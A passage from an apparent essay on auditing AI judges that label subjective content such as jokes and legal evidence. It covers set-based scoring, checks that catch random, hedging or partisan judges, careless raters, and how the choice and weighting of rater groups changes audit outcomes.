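The objection holds for that percentage but not for set-based audits in general. The auditor can separately report results on the 10 clear jokes, on which the coin-tossing judge scores 50%. Ten jokes are enough to catch such a judge but too few to rank good ones, so the auditor should add more clear cases. Comparing the judge's sets with people's sets also catches a judge that hedges by accepting everything. For the joke about the priest, that judge's error would be 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, over six times Judge A's.

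Even in subjective fields, some verdicts are unacceptable to every expert. In one of the legal cases, the software had highlighted fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on" and "[R16] . f . and the" (the bracketed label is the fragment's number). The expert dismissed them as random words. No school of legal thought would accept these fragments as support, though schools may differ on how much evidence a violation requires. All three AI judges rejected them too, so this test would have caught a very bad judge but did not distinguish between the three.

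A judge's verdicts can each be acceptable and still form an indefensible pattern. Suppose raters accept both "offensive" and "harmless" as labels for every joke about politicians, but the judge calls jokes about one party offensive and jokes about the other harmless. An auditor who looks at one joke at a time will miss this pattern, but can find it by changing only the party in each joke and checking whether the verdict changes.

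Raters can also make the sets too wide, for instance by ticking every box to finish sooner. A few items with an obvious answer will show who is doing this.

### Who chooses the raters

All these methods start from a group of raters, and a different group can give a different result. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who weren't, and other work in which raters' demographics affected what they labelled as hate speech. Chehbouni and colleagues also complain that published datasets often omit information about who the annotators were.

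Suppose 80% of devout Catholics would accept calling the joke about the priest offensive, compared with 40% of everyone else. If a tenth of the raters are devout Catholics, the overall figure is 44%. If half are, it is 60%. A site that removes jokes that at least 50% of raters accept calling offensive would keep this one with the first mix of raters and remove it with the second, even though every rater answered honestly.

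The site can measure how each group rates the joke and how many of its readers belong to each group, but no data can show whether it should count every reader equally or give more weight to the people a joke is about. Asking readers would require the site to decide first whom to ask and how to count their answers. If moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, one weighting of the groups may be better than the others, but the site can't identify it from the ratings.

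An auditor who uses experts still has to choose whose judgment to use. The nine people who scored the business proposals came from language research and the IT industry, and a panel of investors might have scored market size quite differently. Whether researchers, investors or future customers should judge a proposal depends on what the scores are for.

Whoever pays for the audit usually picks the raters, and a company that wants its judge to pass can pick lenient ones. Chehbouni and colleagues ask developers to state whose values their criteria reflect and whether anyone should measure the concept at all. An auditor can also publish the rules for recruiting raters before collecting any labels, then recalculate the results with different weights for each group. If the judge passes whether devout Catholics get a tenth of the weight or half, the site doesn't need to decide which share is right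 for this audit. If it passes only when they get a tenth, the site has to explain why that share is right.
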